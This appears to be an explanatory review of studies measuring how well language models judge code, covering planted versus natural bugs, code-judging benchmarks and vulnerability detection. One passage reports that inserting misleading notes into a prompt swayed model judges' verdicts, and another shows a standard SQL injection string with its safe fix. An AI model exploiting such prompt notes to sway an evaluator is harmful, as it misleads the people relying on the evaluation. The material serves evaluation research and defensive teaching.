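| Rename a variable to `var` | 42 | 23 |
| Insert a statement that has no effect | 45 | 15 |

A judge that understood the original should reject the mutant and accept the rewrite. Both models rejected at least 88% of the mutants, and GPT-4-turbo rejected 97% of those in Python. But GPT-4-turbo also rejected 21% of the harmless rewrites in Java and 36% in Python, while GPT-3.5-turbo rejected 46% in Java and 54% in Python.

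GPT-4-turbo's J for Python is therefore 0.97 − 0.36 = 0.61, or 61 points. With only 96 functions, the margin of error is about 10 points. For Java, its J is at least 67 points. GPT-3.5-turbo's J is at least 42 points for Java and 34 for Python.

### The missing control

GPT-4-turbo had accepted all 332 original functions but rejected 36% of the rewritten Python ones. The rewriting may not explain all of these rejections, because a language model can give different answers to the same question, and GPT-4-turbo might have rejected some of the originals if asked again. Crupi and colleagues do not describe judging the unchanged functions a second time, so their experiment can't separate the effect of the rewriting from this inconsistency.

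Other results in the study suggest that the inconsistency could be large. GPT-4-turbo rejected 28% of all the correct Java programs and 54% of the correct Python ones. If its first verdict on a correct program gave no information about its second, it would reject about the same percentages of the rewrites. If it were perfectly consistent and unaffected by harmless changes, it would reject none. It actually rejected 21% and 36%, which is closer to the first case, particularly in Java. If, for example, it would have rejected 15% of the unchanged Java functions when asked again, only 6 of the 21 percentage points would be due to the rewriting.

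J avoids most of this problem because the mutants and the rewrites each received one new verdict, so random rejections largely cancel out. The missing control weakens the claim that harmless changes confuse the judge, but not the claim that the judge can tell many mutants from rewrites.

Two other weaknesses do affect the value of J. First, Crupi and colleagues do not describe running tests on the mutants or the rewrites, so some mutants may not have compiled and others may have been equivalent to the original. Second, they counted any rejection of a mutant as a success, without checking whether the judge had found the planted bug. GPT-3.5-turbo rejected about half of the rewrites, which had no bug, so it may well have rejected many mutants for reasons unrelated to the bug.

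### Why GPT-4-turbo did worse on code that models got wrong

In the same study, GPT-4-turbo also judged programs written by eight language models and solutions written by humans. It did far worse on the programs that failed their tests than on the mutants.

| GPT-4-turbo (2023) | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate, faulty code written by models | 50% | 65% |
| False-rejection rate, all correct code | 28% | 54% |
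| J | 22 points | 11 points |
| Catch rate, mutants | at least 88% | 97% |
| False-rejection rate, harmless rewrites | 21% | 36% |
| J | at least 67 points | 61 points |

In Python, J is 50 points higher in the planted-bug experiment. The catch rate accounts for 32 of those points and the false-rejection rate for 18. In Java, J is at least 45 points higher, and all but 7 of those points come from the catch rate.

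Selecting programs that both judges had already accepted explains part of this. It removed correct programs that were hard for the judges to assess, which should lower the false-rejection rate on the rewrites. Its effect on the catch rate is less clear. The selected programs may be simpler, which would make their bugs easier to catch, but a judge that accepted a program might also be more likely to accept its mutant. Including programs the judges had rejected would not have measured this effect, because a judge that rejects the original will probably reject the mutant too, whether or not it detects the bug.

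Missing information is a second possible explanation. Crupi and colleagues examined a sample of 15 false acceptances from each of their eight judges. They attributed 37% to bugs the judge didn't notice, such as leaving out a null check that the description had asked for. In 32%, the judge didn't know about other code that a correct solution needed to use, and in 27% the description was ambiguous. These last two problems are less likely with a mutant of a program the judge accepted, because the judge had enough information to recognise the original as correct.

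This explanation probably isn't sufficient either. If GPT-4-turbo's errors had the same mix of causes as the whole sample, and better information had let it catch every faulty program in the last two groups, its catch rate would have risen from 50% to about 80% in Java and from 65% to about 86% in Python. Both rates are still lower than its rates on mutants. Crupi and colleagues also found the same results when they analyzed only the 80 Java and 58 Python problems that needed no outside code.

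GPT-4-turbo rejected nearly half of the human-written Java solutions, even though they are part of the published benchmark. Memory of published solutions could also produce a high catch rate on mutants, but it should have made the model especially willing to accept these solutions.

The remaining explanation is that mutants look wrong, because a random mutation leaves a strange operator or constant in code that otherwise makes sense. When a language model gets a task wrong, its code tends to be consistent with that error, so no single line looks out of place. The high rejection rate on harmless rewrites fits this explanation, because a variable named `var` or a statement with no effect also looks odd. Crupi and colleagues did not test this explanation directly. A direct test would compare planted and natural bugs in solutions to the same problems, without selecting programs that the judge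 had already accepted.

### Code written by people

Crupi and colleagues also found that all eight judges underrated human-written code. They subtracted the test result (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure) from the judge's verdict (1 for "correct", 0 for "wrong") and averaged the differences. For Java methods written by people, GPT-4-turbo's average was −0.47 and GPT-3.5-turbo's was −0.72. For each language model's code, both judges' averages were zero or above.

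That comparison exaggerates the difference. The researchers kept only problems whose human-written solution passed the tests, so the only error a judge could make on those solutions was to reject correct code, and its average could not be above zero. Many of the models' programs were faulty, and accepting those raised the judge's average for that group.

A fairer comparison uses only correct programs. GPT-4-turbo's −0.47 means it rejected 47% of the correct human-written Java methods. Its rejection rate for all correct Java methods was 28%, and since that figure includes the human-written ones, the rate for correct model-written methods must have been below 28%. GPT-4-turbo therefore rejected correct methods more often when humans had written them, but the cause is uncertain. Crupi and colleagues suggest that human code looks less natural to a language model. The human-written methods could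 also be harder on average, because they cover every problem, while correct model-written methods exist only for problems that some model could solve.

Hardly any of the gap seems to come from judges favouring their own code. GPT-4-turbo overrated its own code only negligibly more than other models' code, and the other capable judges showed no such bias.

Crupi and colleagues examined a sample of cases in which judges rejected correct programs. The most common error, found in 33% of them, was criticising statements that were not in the program or reporting a requirement as missing when the code fulfilled it. In another 19%, the judge misread a statement. Changing the prompt made little difference for GPT-4-turbo, whose agreement with the tests stayed low under all four prompts tried, including two that asked for step-by-step reasoning.

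### Planted-bug tests from 2026

Newer models miss few planted bugs in short programs. In Jin and Chen's paired tests, three closed models accepted 0 to 8.5% of the faulty HumanEval programs. How often a model rejects correct code is now more informative than how often it accepts faulty code.

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) compares planted and natural bugs on the same tasks, which is necessary to test the explanation about odd-looking mutants. The programs are in Verilog, a language for describing chip circuits. Each of the 42 designs has a correct version, a mutant of it, and a faulty version that a language model wrote while trying to solve the task. Twelve models judged each program separately without running it.

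| | Accepted by the judges |
|---|---|
| Mutants | 9 of 504 (1.8%) |
| Faulty code written by models | 28 of 504 (5.6%) |

The judges missed natural bugs about three times as often as mutants, and the difference went the same way for ten of the twelve models. Mahmud suggests that this is because a mutant changes one visible symbol, while a model's bug sits in code "that was generated to look right". The result is better evidence than the comparison within Crupi and colleagues' study, because the task was the same and nobody had selected programs that the judges accepted. Still, the ratio is uncertain, because the 504 verdicts in each row concern only 42 designs and the judges tended to fail on the same ones.

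The gap is also smaller here, at under 4 percentage points, compared with 32 in Python and at least 38 in Java for GPT-4-turbo. Better models could explain this, but so could the tasks, since the Verilog modules are mostly self-contained and Mahmud removed tasks with incomplete specifications.

Overall, the judges rejected 21% to 22% of the correct versions of the 42 designs, and they accepted either kind of faulty program far less often. The rejection rate for correct programs varied widely between models. On a larger set of 114 designs, most of them with natural bugs, Claude Haiku 5.5 (2026) rejected 1.8% of the correct programs, GPT-5.4 (2026) rejected 28.9% and GPT-4.1 (2025) rejected 58.8%. All three caught at least 96% of the faulty ones.

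Mahmud's results also show that a few wrong labels can matter a lot when judges make few errors. Six programs in the original set of 120 pairs behaved exactly as required but were labelled buggy only because quirks in the simulator made them fail their tests. Before Mahmud removed them, they accounted for half of the bugs the judges had supposedly missed.

A second study from 2026 suggests that the ability to catch planted bugs is partly separate from the ability to catch natural ones. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation*, Amin, Watanobe and colleagues (2026) used 517 programs that 15 people had submitted, with AI help, to 13 new contest problems. Four judges estimated the probability that each program was correct. The researchers measured how well the estimates ranked accepted programs above rejected ones, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. They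 then planted single defects in accepted programs and, as a control, made edits that did not change what the programs did.

| Judge | Ranking people's submissions | Detecting planted defects |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Gemini | 0.77 | 0.75 |

Claude led on the planted defects by more than the margin of error, but Gemini had a slight lead on the real submissions that could be due to chance. Choosing a judge by the planted defects alone would favour Claude, even though it showed no advantage on the real submissions.

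### Catch rates by kind of bug

An overall catch rate doesn't show whether a judge is more likely to miss a boundary error, a missing case or a wrong operator. Crupi and colleagues report a single rate for all their mutants, and McAleese and colleagues do not divide planted bugs by kind either. Some newer studies divide them by kind, but in more specialised settings.

*An Empirical Study of Foundation Models for Variability-Induced Compilation Errors* (2026) planted faults in C code that can be compiled in many configurations. The faults stop some configurations from compiling, unlike subtle bugs that let a program run but produce wrong results. The model found every fault in eight categories, including wrong operators, wrong initial values and damaged control structures. It missed six faults in all, including three of the 19 that involved pointers, structure members or array access. It therefore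 caught 84% of that group, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 97%. Several of the categories with perfect scores were also small. A study would need hundreds of planted bugs of each kind to show moderate differences in catch rate.

*STMutants* (2026) suggests that how hard a bug is to catch may depend less on the type of edit than on how long its effect takes to appear, so the same small change to a comparison can be easier to catch in one program than in another. The study tested three language models on 108 mutants of programs for industrial controllers, which run a program in a repeating cycle and carry some values over from one cycle to the next. None of the models made a mistake on two programs with clearly defined boundary conditions, one for matrices and one for traffic lights. They were unreliable when a fault changed a stored value and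 the output went wrong only some cycles later. To detect such a fault by reading, a model has to follow the stored values through each cycle.

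## Benchmarks of programs that were wrong without anyone planting a bug

Programmers and code-writing models misread descriptions, forget cases and choose methods that are too slow. A benchmark of such mistakes tests a judge on faults it would encounter in use, but nobody controls their size or kind. The correct program in the comparison is also usually written separately. For instance, one model might write an exam-score function that returns the number of passes instead of the fraction, while another writes the correct compact version. Those two programs differ in almost every line, so a judge could prefer the right one without noticing the mistake.

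### CodeJudge-Eval

In *CodeJudge-Eval*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2024) had 16 language models write solutions to 5,000 programming problems and ran all 80,000 programs on the problems' tests. They dropped problems with few tests, which a wrong program could easily pass. For each remaining problem, they kept at most one program per kind of result, such as correct, wrong answer, crash or too slow. This left 1,860 programs, of which 178 were correct.

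In the easiest version of the task, the judge decides whether a program is correct, fails to compile or has some other error. Always answering "some other error" scores 81.2%. GPT-4o (2024) scored 84.3% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) 80.1%, both close to that baseline. Mistral-Nemo (2024), a small open model, scored 9.6%, almost exactly the score for accepting every program. Zhao and colleagues therefore prefer an F1 score that weights the three answers equally. On that measure, Claude 3.5 Sonnet led with 50.8%, compared with 25.7% for random guessing.

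The set also shows how easily correct and faulty programs can differ in something other than the fault. GPT-4 wrote 100 of the 178 correct programs but only 85 of the 1,682 faulty ones. Without checking any code, a judge that accepted everything by GPT-4 and rejected everything else would have a catch rate of 95%, a false-rejection rate of 44% and a J of 51 points. The judges were not told who wrote each program, and there is no evidence that they guessed, but they could have gained in the same way by favouring tidy code.

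Zhao and colleagues found that a model often misjudged other models' programs, even when it had written a correct program for the same problem.

### CodeJudgeBench

A year later, Jiang and colleagues built CodeJudgeBench from 1,055 contest problems published between May 2023 and April 2025. They sampled several solutions to each problem from models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A program that passed all the tests counted as good, and one that failed any test counted as bad. They then paired a good and a bad program by the same model, which prevents the authorship problem in CodeJudge-Eval. The benchmark has 5,352 pairs in three tasks:

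- In code generation (2,103 pairs), the judge picks the correct one of two solutions.
- In code repair (2,409 pairs), it sees a faulty program with its error message and picks the correct one of two attempted repairs.
- In test generation (840 pairs), it sees a problem and two proposed tests, each an input with an expected output, and picks the test whose output is right.

The last task has no program to judge, so its results are little evidence of how well the judges find bugs. The table lists the accuracy of seven of the 26 judges. Guessing would score 50%.

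| Judge | Code generation | Code repair | Test generation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 82.0% | 84.9% | 79.5% | 82.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet (2025) | 79.2% | 83.3% | 77.3% | 79.9% |
| QwQ-32B (2025), best open model | 76.9% | 78.2% | 74.1% | 76.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 66.3% | 70.9% | 65.7% | 67.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 (2024) | 58.3% | 65.9% | 53.2% | 59.1% |
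| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite (2025) | 53.2% | 55.0% | 51.4% | 53.2% |
| AceCodeRM-7B (2025), worst average | 54.0% | 45.6% | 59.2% | 52.9% |

Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, did much better than the others. Qwen3-8B (2025), a small reasoning model, averaged 65.6%, while Self-Taught-70B, which is almost nine times as large and was trained specifically to judge, averaged 56.4%.

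Jiang and colleagues also sorted the pairs into easy, medium and hard, defining a hard pair as one that few strong judges had got right. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 62.2% on the hard code-generation pairs, and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (2025) scored 36.6%, well below chance. These low scores partly follow from how the hard pairs were chosen, so they don't show that the faults are hard by any independent measure.

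The judges' accuracy depended heavily on which model had written the programs. When twelve judges saw only the code, they averaged 79.5% on pairs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 62.1% on pairs by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Jiang and colleagues suspect that style and formatting influence the verdicts. The choice of problems is another likely cause. Each pair comes from a problem that the same model sometimes solved and sometimes failed, so a stronger model's pairs come from harder problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 17.6 points worse on its own code than on Claude's, close to the average gap of 17.4 points for all twelve judges, so it was not unusually bad at judging its own code.

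Comments in the code had a small effect. Removing them lowered average accuracy from 70.3% to 69.3%, although Claude 4 Sonnet improved slightly.

### Changing the order of the programs

Some judges' accuracy changes with the order of the two programs in a CodeJudgeBench pair, and the position they favour can depend on the task. Qwen3-32B (2025) judged code generation more accurately when the correct program came first, but code repair more accurately when it came second. Order affected Gemini 2.5 Pro the least.

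*Bias in the Loop* reran the benchmark in 2026, mostly with small models from 2024 and 2025. Qwen3-4B (2025) chose the correct solution 67.5% of the time when it came first and 75.4% when it came second. The researchers then added a note to the prompt saying that the first solution had detailed step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose to 74.4% when the first solution was correct and fell to 69.8% when it was wrong. The programs had not changed, so the note must have influenced the judge. Larger commercial models can be affected too. A note that one answer included "engaging trivia" cut a GPT model's accuracy at choosing tests from 77.5% to 62.5%.

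The Qwen3-4B percentages may overstate the model's accuracy, because it gave a verdict in the required form on only about 44% of inputs. The rerun also doesn't show how the strongest models of 2026 would do on CodeJudgeBench.

### Choosing between two programs and judging one

A choice between two programs can be related to J. Suppose a judge gives a separate verdict on each program in a pair, picks the one it accepted, and flips a coin if both got the same verdict. With the same shares of pairs as before (*D* for both verdicts right, *I* for both wrong, *R* for both programs rejected, *A* for both accepted),

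accuracy = *D* + (*R* + *A*)/2 = (1 + *D* − *I*)/2 = (1 + J)/2

By this formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro's 82.0% on code generation would correspond to a J of 64 points. Its J on single programs is probably lower, because seeing both programs helps.

Jiang and colleagues had ten open models score each program separately, which gives an idea of how much seeing both programs together helps. Qwen3-14B (2025) scored the correct program higher in 45.5% of pairs and the faulty one higher in 7.6%, and tied the rest. Breaking the ties with a coin flip would give it an accuracy of 68.9%, compared with 72.4% when it saw both programs together. For R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the same calculation gives 44.8%, compared with 67.1% when it saw both. All ten models did better when they saw both programs, by about 3 to 22 points.

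The judge can choose correctly without finding the bug. It can rely on exactly one program being right, so it only needs to decide which looks worse. The prompt also instructs it to solve the problem itself first, so it can pick the program that resembles its own solution. A correct choice therefore shows that the judge can use some difference between the programs, but not that it could have rejected the faulty program if shown it alone, or explained what was wrong with it.

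Pairwise accuracy is more relevant when someone has to pick one of several solutions a model has produced, but the judge then has to get more than one comparison right. Jiang and colleagues sampled five solutions per problem and counted a success only when the judge preferred a correct program to every wrong one. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 81.9% of cases when judging Claude 3.7 Sonnet's programs and 42.5% when judging its own.

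Researchers sometimes use CodeJudgeBench to choose a judge for a different job. *DevBench* (2026), a benchmark of code completion, cites a CodeJudgeBench score of 74.66 as one reason for choosing Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025). It has the judge rate completions one at a time for relevance and helpfulness, partly to avoid order effects. The CodeJudgeBench score is weak support for that use. The judge's ratings also correlated with people's at 0.81 across 450 completions, which is better support.

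### Asking whether a program violates a stated property

Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces*, asked a narrower question about single programs. They gave 14 models a C program and one property, such as "always terminates" or "never reads or writes memory it shouldn't", and asked whether the property held. This example is slightly simplified from one of their programs:

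```c
unsigned int x = any_value();
while (x != 0)
    x = x - 2;
```

The loop ends whenever `x` starts as an even number. If `x` starts at 1, subtracting 2 wraps around to 4,294,967,295, the largest value the variable can hold. That number is also odd, so `x` stays odd and never reaches 0. One such input is enough to violate the property.

The programs came from SV-COMP, a competition for formal verification tools, which reason about all possible inputs instead of running a sample of tests. Bayer and colleagues used the competition's established answers as labels. A "correct" label therefore means more than that the program passed some tests, but it covers only the one property in question. Some of the programs were written to challenge the tools, so not every fault was an accidental mistake.

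About 80% of the programs in the original collection satisfy their property. Bayer and colleagues selected 500 tasks, 100 for each of five properties, so that exactly half had a violation. They removed the comments, which might have revealed the answer, and did not turn on extended reasoning. The table gives averages over four runs for eight of the models, counting unreadable answers as wrong.

| Judge | Catch rate | False-rejection rate | J (points) | Catch rate, programs over 100 lines |
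|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (2026) | 92.0% | 1.7% | 90.3 | 82.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (2025) | 87.8% | 4.2% | 83.6 | 75.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (2025) | 90.8% | 8.1% | 82.7 | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | 84.2% | 5.1% | 79.1 | 67.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B (2025) | 84.1% | 15.2% | 68.9 | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-32B (2025) | 56.9% | 4.6% | 52.3 | 34.4% |
| Mistral Large 3 (2025) | 50.2% | 2.2% | 48.0 | 12.5% |
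| Qwen3-Coder-30B (2025) | 38.7% | 2.5% | 36.2 | 16.1% |

Larger models did not reliably catch more violations. GPT-OSS-20B, with about 20 billion parameters, caught far more than Mistral Large 3, which has 675 billion. Memory errors were the hardest to catch overall, and even Claude Opus 4.7 missed about one in seven.

Bayer and colleagues tried extended reasoning on two models, and it helped one of them. The reported averages imply that it raised Qwen3-32B's catch rate from 57% to about 78% with almost no change in false rejections. Qwen3-8B's catch rate didn't improve with reasoning alone, but it rose to 67.3% when the researchers also trained the model on 3,208 records from a tool that had traced how bugs arise in other C programs. J rose by only about 5 points, because the trained model often ran out of space before giving a verdict, and those cases counted as errors.

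### Reading the ratio of 7.2 to 1

In one run, the 14 models gave 1,217 wrong answers. They missed a violation in 1,069 cases and reported one that wasn't there in 148, a ratio of 7.2 to 1. With about 3,500 verdicts on programs with a violation and about 3,500 on programs without one, the false-acceptance rate was about 31% and the false-rejection rate about 4%. The ratio depends on the share of programs that have a violation, so the next table applies these two rates to 7,000 verdicts with different shares of faulty programs.

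| Programs with a violation | Missed violations | False reports | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in the study | 1,069 | 148 | 7.2 to 1 |
| 20%, as in the original collection | 428 | 237 | 1.8 to 1 |
| 12% | 257 | 260 | about 1 to 1 |

In a project where one program in twenty had a violation, false reports would outnumber misses. Going by error rates, the models as a group still lean strongly towards accepting programs, but not every model does. Six of the 14 models, from the Qwen and Mistral families, account for roughly three quarters of the misses. The two GPT-OSS models missed violations about as often as they rejected sound programs.

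### Why these judges accept too much

By contrast, GPT-4-turbo rejected more than half of the correct Python programs in Crupi and colleagues' study, and Llama-3.1-8B rejected over 90% of those in Jin and Chen's. The wording of the question probably explains much of the difference. Jin and Chen asked whether the code met the requirement, so a judge could answer No because of any apparent flaw, even one unrelated to the requirement. Bayer and colleagues named one property and told the model to answer OKAY "even if there are problems with the code" as long as that property held, which removes many of the usual reasons for rejecting a correct program.

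The same instruction might also encourage a judge to excuse a violation it has noticed. Bayer and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 sort the 1,069 misses by cause, and it classified 292 as violations the judges had noticed but excused. Without those, there would still have been 777 misses, about five times the number of false reports.

I think the rest of the lean comes mainly from what a judge answers when it finds nothing. A violation needs only one bad input, so a judge that can't find one will tend to answer OKAY. Violations are easier to miss in longer programs. This fits the results for programs over 100 lines, where most models caught far fewer violations but still recognised most of the sound programs. When the question is whether code meets a requirement, a judge that can't follow an unusual solution may instead answer No, because it hasn't confirmed that the code is right.

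Bayer and colleagues did not ask about the same programs both ways, which would have tested this explanation. The choice of model must also matter, since the GPT-OSS models had the same instructions and leaned only slightly.

### Comparing planted and unplanted faults

These results can't be compared directly with those for planted bugs. Three closed models in Jin and Chen's tests accepted at most 8.5% of the faulty HumanEval programs, while the best judge in CodeJudgeBench chose the faulty program in 18% of the code-generation pairs. But HumanEval problems are much easier than contest problems, and CodeJudgeBench includes only problems on which the code-writing model sometimes failed. The tasks also differ, since Jin and Chen's models accepted or rejected a program and CodeJudgeBench's judges chose between two. These differences could produce the gap even if planted and unplanted bugs of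 the same difficulty were equally easy to catch.

Mahmud's study of chip designs remains the better comparison because it tested judges on both planted and unplanted faults in the same tasks. The judges missed unplanted faults about three times as often as mutants (planted faults). CodeJudgeBench and the property study don't include versions of their own programs with planted bugs, so they can't confirm that ratio for ordinary software.

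CodeJudgeBench suggests that any such ratio will change over time. How hard a mutant is to catch depends on the original program and the change made to it, but for an unplanted fault it also depends on who wrote the program. If judges find the remaining mistakes of stronger programmers harder to spot, as the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro's code suggest, a catch rate measured on code from 2025 models may overstate how often judges will catch faults in code from later models.

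A fairer comparison would start with a program that a model got wrong and make the smallest correction that fixes it. The tester would then plant a different bug of the same size in the corrected program. The judge would assess all three versions separately. Since they share the same problem, author and style, the two faulty versions would differ mainly in where the bug came from. The code-repair task in CodeJudgeBench partly matches this design, because both candidates are repairs of the same program. However, a repair can change any amount of the program, and the judge also sees the error message from a failed test, which it wouldn't have when reading a new program.

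## Security flaws in code that otherwise works

Unlike most of the bugs described so far, a security flaw can leave a program's results correct for everyone who uses it as intended. The program fails only when an attacker sends it input that an ordinary user wouldn't, so it passes tests written for ordinary use. A judge has to find that input itself. It often has no description of what the code should do, and such descriptions seldom list what an attacker must not be able to do.

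### A query that an attacker can rewrite

This Python function looks up a student's exam scores in a database:

```python
def find_scores(db, name):
    query = "SELECT score FROM results WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()
```

The function writes a command in SQL, the language most databases use, by joining the student's name to fixed text. For the name `Ana`, the command ends in `WHERE name = 'Ana'`, and the database returns Ana's scores. In an attack called SQL injection, somebody enters `' OR '1'='1` as the name, and the command ends in `WHERE name = '' OR '1'='1'`. The second condition is always true, so the function returns everyone's scores.

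The safe version sends the name separately:

```python
def find_scores(db, name):
    query = "SELECT score FROM results WHERE name = ?"
    return db.execute(query, (name,)).fetchall()
```

The database treats whatever replaces the `?` as a name, never as part of the command. Both versions give the same result for Ana and almost any other student. But the apostrophe in `O'Brien` makes the first version crash, so a tester could find the flaw without thinking about attackers.

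Whether an attacker can exploit the first version depends on code outside the function. If a web page passes on whatever a visitor types, the flaw is serious. If the program only uses names from a fixed list, or has already rejected any name with an apostrophe, the attack fails. A judge given only these three lines doesn't have enough information to determine which case applies.

### PrimeVul's vulnerable and repaired functions

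In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) built PrimeVul, a collection of C and C++ functions from real projects. They started from commits (recorded changes to a project) that fixed a security flaw, and took the function before the fix as the vulnerable version and the function after it as the repaired one.

Such a commit often changes other functions too, for instance to tidy them. Earlier collections labelled every changed function vulnerable, and manual checks found that only 25% to 60% of those labels were right. PrimeVul includes a function only if the commit changed no other function, or if the public record of the flaw pointed to it. In samples checked by hand, 86% of the labels from the first rule and 92% from the second were right. Ding and colleagues then kept 5,480 pairs in which the two versions shared at least 80% of their text.

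As in the earlier paired tests, J is the "both right" share minus the "both wrong" share. "Flagged" means the judge called the function vulnerable.

| Judge, on PrimeVul's test pairs | Both right | Both flagged | Both cleared | Both wrong | J (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2-7B (2024), trained on PrimeVul | 2.3% | 8.2% | 88.3% | 1.2% | 1.1 |
| GPT-3.5, step-by-step reasoning | 6.2% | 4.8% | 83.5% | 5.5% | 0.7 |
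| GPT-4, step-by-step reasoning | 12.9% | 54.3% | 24.5% | 8.3% | 4.6 |
| Random guessing | 22.7% | 26.2% | 26.4% | 24.7% | −2.0 |

Ding and colleagues' conclusion that GPT-4 did no better than guessing is slightly too harsh, because guessing also gets both versions wrong in about a quarter of the pairs. GPT-4's J is a little above zero, with a margin of error of about 4 points. But the model gave both versions the same answer in almost four out of five pairs.

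Scores on unpaired functions can look much better. StarCoder2-7B had an F1 score of 68% when trained and tested on BigVul, an older dataset. The BigVul-trained model scored 3% on PrimeVul, and training on PrimeVul instead raised the score to 18%. The model trained on PrimeVul was 97.0% accurate on that test set, but calling every function safe would have been 97.3% accurate, because only 695 of the 25,911 functions in the full test set are vulnerable.

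### Newer models on the same kind of test

Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, tested seven newer models on pairs from PrimeVul, four other published sets and a larger set of their own. Each model saw one function at a time and judged whether it contained "a memory-safety or security vulnerability". The researchers collected three answers per function from each model and used the majority verdict. The table shows results for six of the models on 1,000 pairs from the researchers' own set.

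| Judge | Both right | Catch rate | False-rejection rate | J (points) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 (2026) | 25.4% | 78.4% | 56.7% | 21.7 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) | 17.7% | 71.0% | 55.2% | 15.8 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-8B (2025) | 20.7% | 65.0% | 55.5% | 9.5 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.2 (2025) | 11.1% | 93.0% | 83.8% | 9.2 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-Coder (2025) | 10.2% | 51.3% | 44.5% | 6.8 | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (2025) | 8.2% | 75.6% | 73.0% | 2.6 | 0.61 |
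| Always "vulnerable" | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0.67 |

GPT-5.2 had the highest F1 of the seven models, but a judge that flags everything would have matched that score. Across all sets and models, F1 mostly followed how often a model flagged both functions and was almost unrelated to how often it got both right.

On PrimeVul's own pairs, the seven models got both functions right 7% to 18% of the time. GPT-4's 12.9% from 2024 is in the middle of that range, so the newer models show no clear progress on this test after two years. Size also made little difference. Cichoń and Dmitruk ran 61 smaller open models as well, and the best of them matched Grok 4.3. For 37 of the 68 models, J was too close to zero to distinguish the model's performance from guessing.

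### Why the paired scores stay low

Claude Opus 4.7 had a J of 90 points when Bayer and colleagues asked it about a named property of a C program. Claude Opus 4.8 had a J of 16 points on the vulnerability pairs. The newer model is unlikely to be that much worse at reading C, which suggests that the gap comes from the difference in tasks.

One possible cause is missing context. Ding and colleagues warned that judging a function on its own "may be asking an impossible question", even for a person. *Mono* (2025) tested this by giving 13 models the same pairs with and without related code from the project. The extra code raised the share of pairs judged correctly for every model, but only by 1.5% to 7.2%. The best result was 47%, from DeepSeek-R1 (2025), which must therefore have judged around 40% or more correctly without the extra code. In Cichoń and Dmitruk's tests, the same model judged only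 12% to 18% correctly.

The studies used different sets and also asked different questions. The prompts in *Mono* defined the type of flaw to look for, while Cichoń and Dmitruk asked about any vulnerability. The open question makes answers about repaired functions harder to score, because a repaired function may contain a second flaw that the fix didn't touch. *SBVUL* (2026) sampled 200 PrimeVul pairs and found that the longest vulnerable function had 2,411 lines. A judge that flags the repaired version of such a function could well be right, but the score would count a false rejection. *DREA* (2026), which introduces a set of 100 Python pairs with the whole project as it stood before and after each fix, likewise explicitly gives no credit to a judge that flags a repaired function for a different kind of flaw.

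Wrong labels add to the problem. Ding and colleagues checked 50 functions labelled vulnerable in VulnPatchPairs, one of the five published sets, and found that only 36% of the labels were right.

A statement of what the code is supposed to guarantee might also help the judge. Cichoń and Dmitruk cite a system of several cooperating agents that first writes such a statement and then judges the function against it. It got both functions right in 64% of PrimeVul's 435 test pairs, far more than any single model given only the function.

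Cichoń and Dmitruk also tested whether models detect flaws that their verdicts miss. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the numbers inside a model as it read each function. When the vulnerable and repaired versions were of similar length, the probe typically ranked the vulnerable one as more suspicious 78% of the time. For the six models whose verdicts were scored in the same way, the verdicts did so only 50% to 57% of the time. However, most repairs add code, such as a check on the size of an input, and the probe may have learned to recognise the added code. When the repair removed code, the probe was right only about 55% of the time. Its results are therefore weak evidence that the models understood the flaws.

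### Planted flaws in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a competition in which software systems had to find and repair security flaws without human help. In the final, in August 2025, seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours on real open-source programs in C and Java, ranging from 16,000 to 4.9 million lines of code. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers planted 63 flaws in these programs. They modelled most of the flaws on old ones but wrote them by hand, so that a language model couldn't simply remember them.

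To get credit for finding a flaw, a system had to submit an input that triggered it, for example by crashing the program. Together, the seven teams' systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). DARPA first gave the number of planted flaws as 70, so some older accounts give lower percentages.

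All the teams used fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. Zhang and colleagues later ran ordinary fuzzers on the same programs, without a language model, to measure how much fuzzing could do alone.

| Planted flaws | Total | Found by fuzzing alone | Found by the teams but not by fuzzing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 40 | 30 | 8 |
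| Java | 23 | 4 | 14 |
| All | 63 | 34 | 22 |

If the teams found 54 flaws and fuzzing alone would have missed 22, it could have found the other 32, or 59%. Fuzzers' actual share of the work may have differed, because most teams passed inputs back and forth between fuzzers and language models. The teams' spending also suggests that fuzzing played a large part. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, they spent $359,000 in total, $82,000 of it on language models and the rest on computing.

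The language models probably contributed most where random inputs rarely get past the first check. Triggering some of the Java flaws, for instance, required a valid spreadsheet or a correctly compressed file. A model could read the source code, work out the format and write a short script to produce such a file. Of the 22 flaws that fuzzing alone missed, 15 were in tasks that showed the system a recent change to the program, which indicated where to look.

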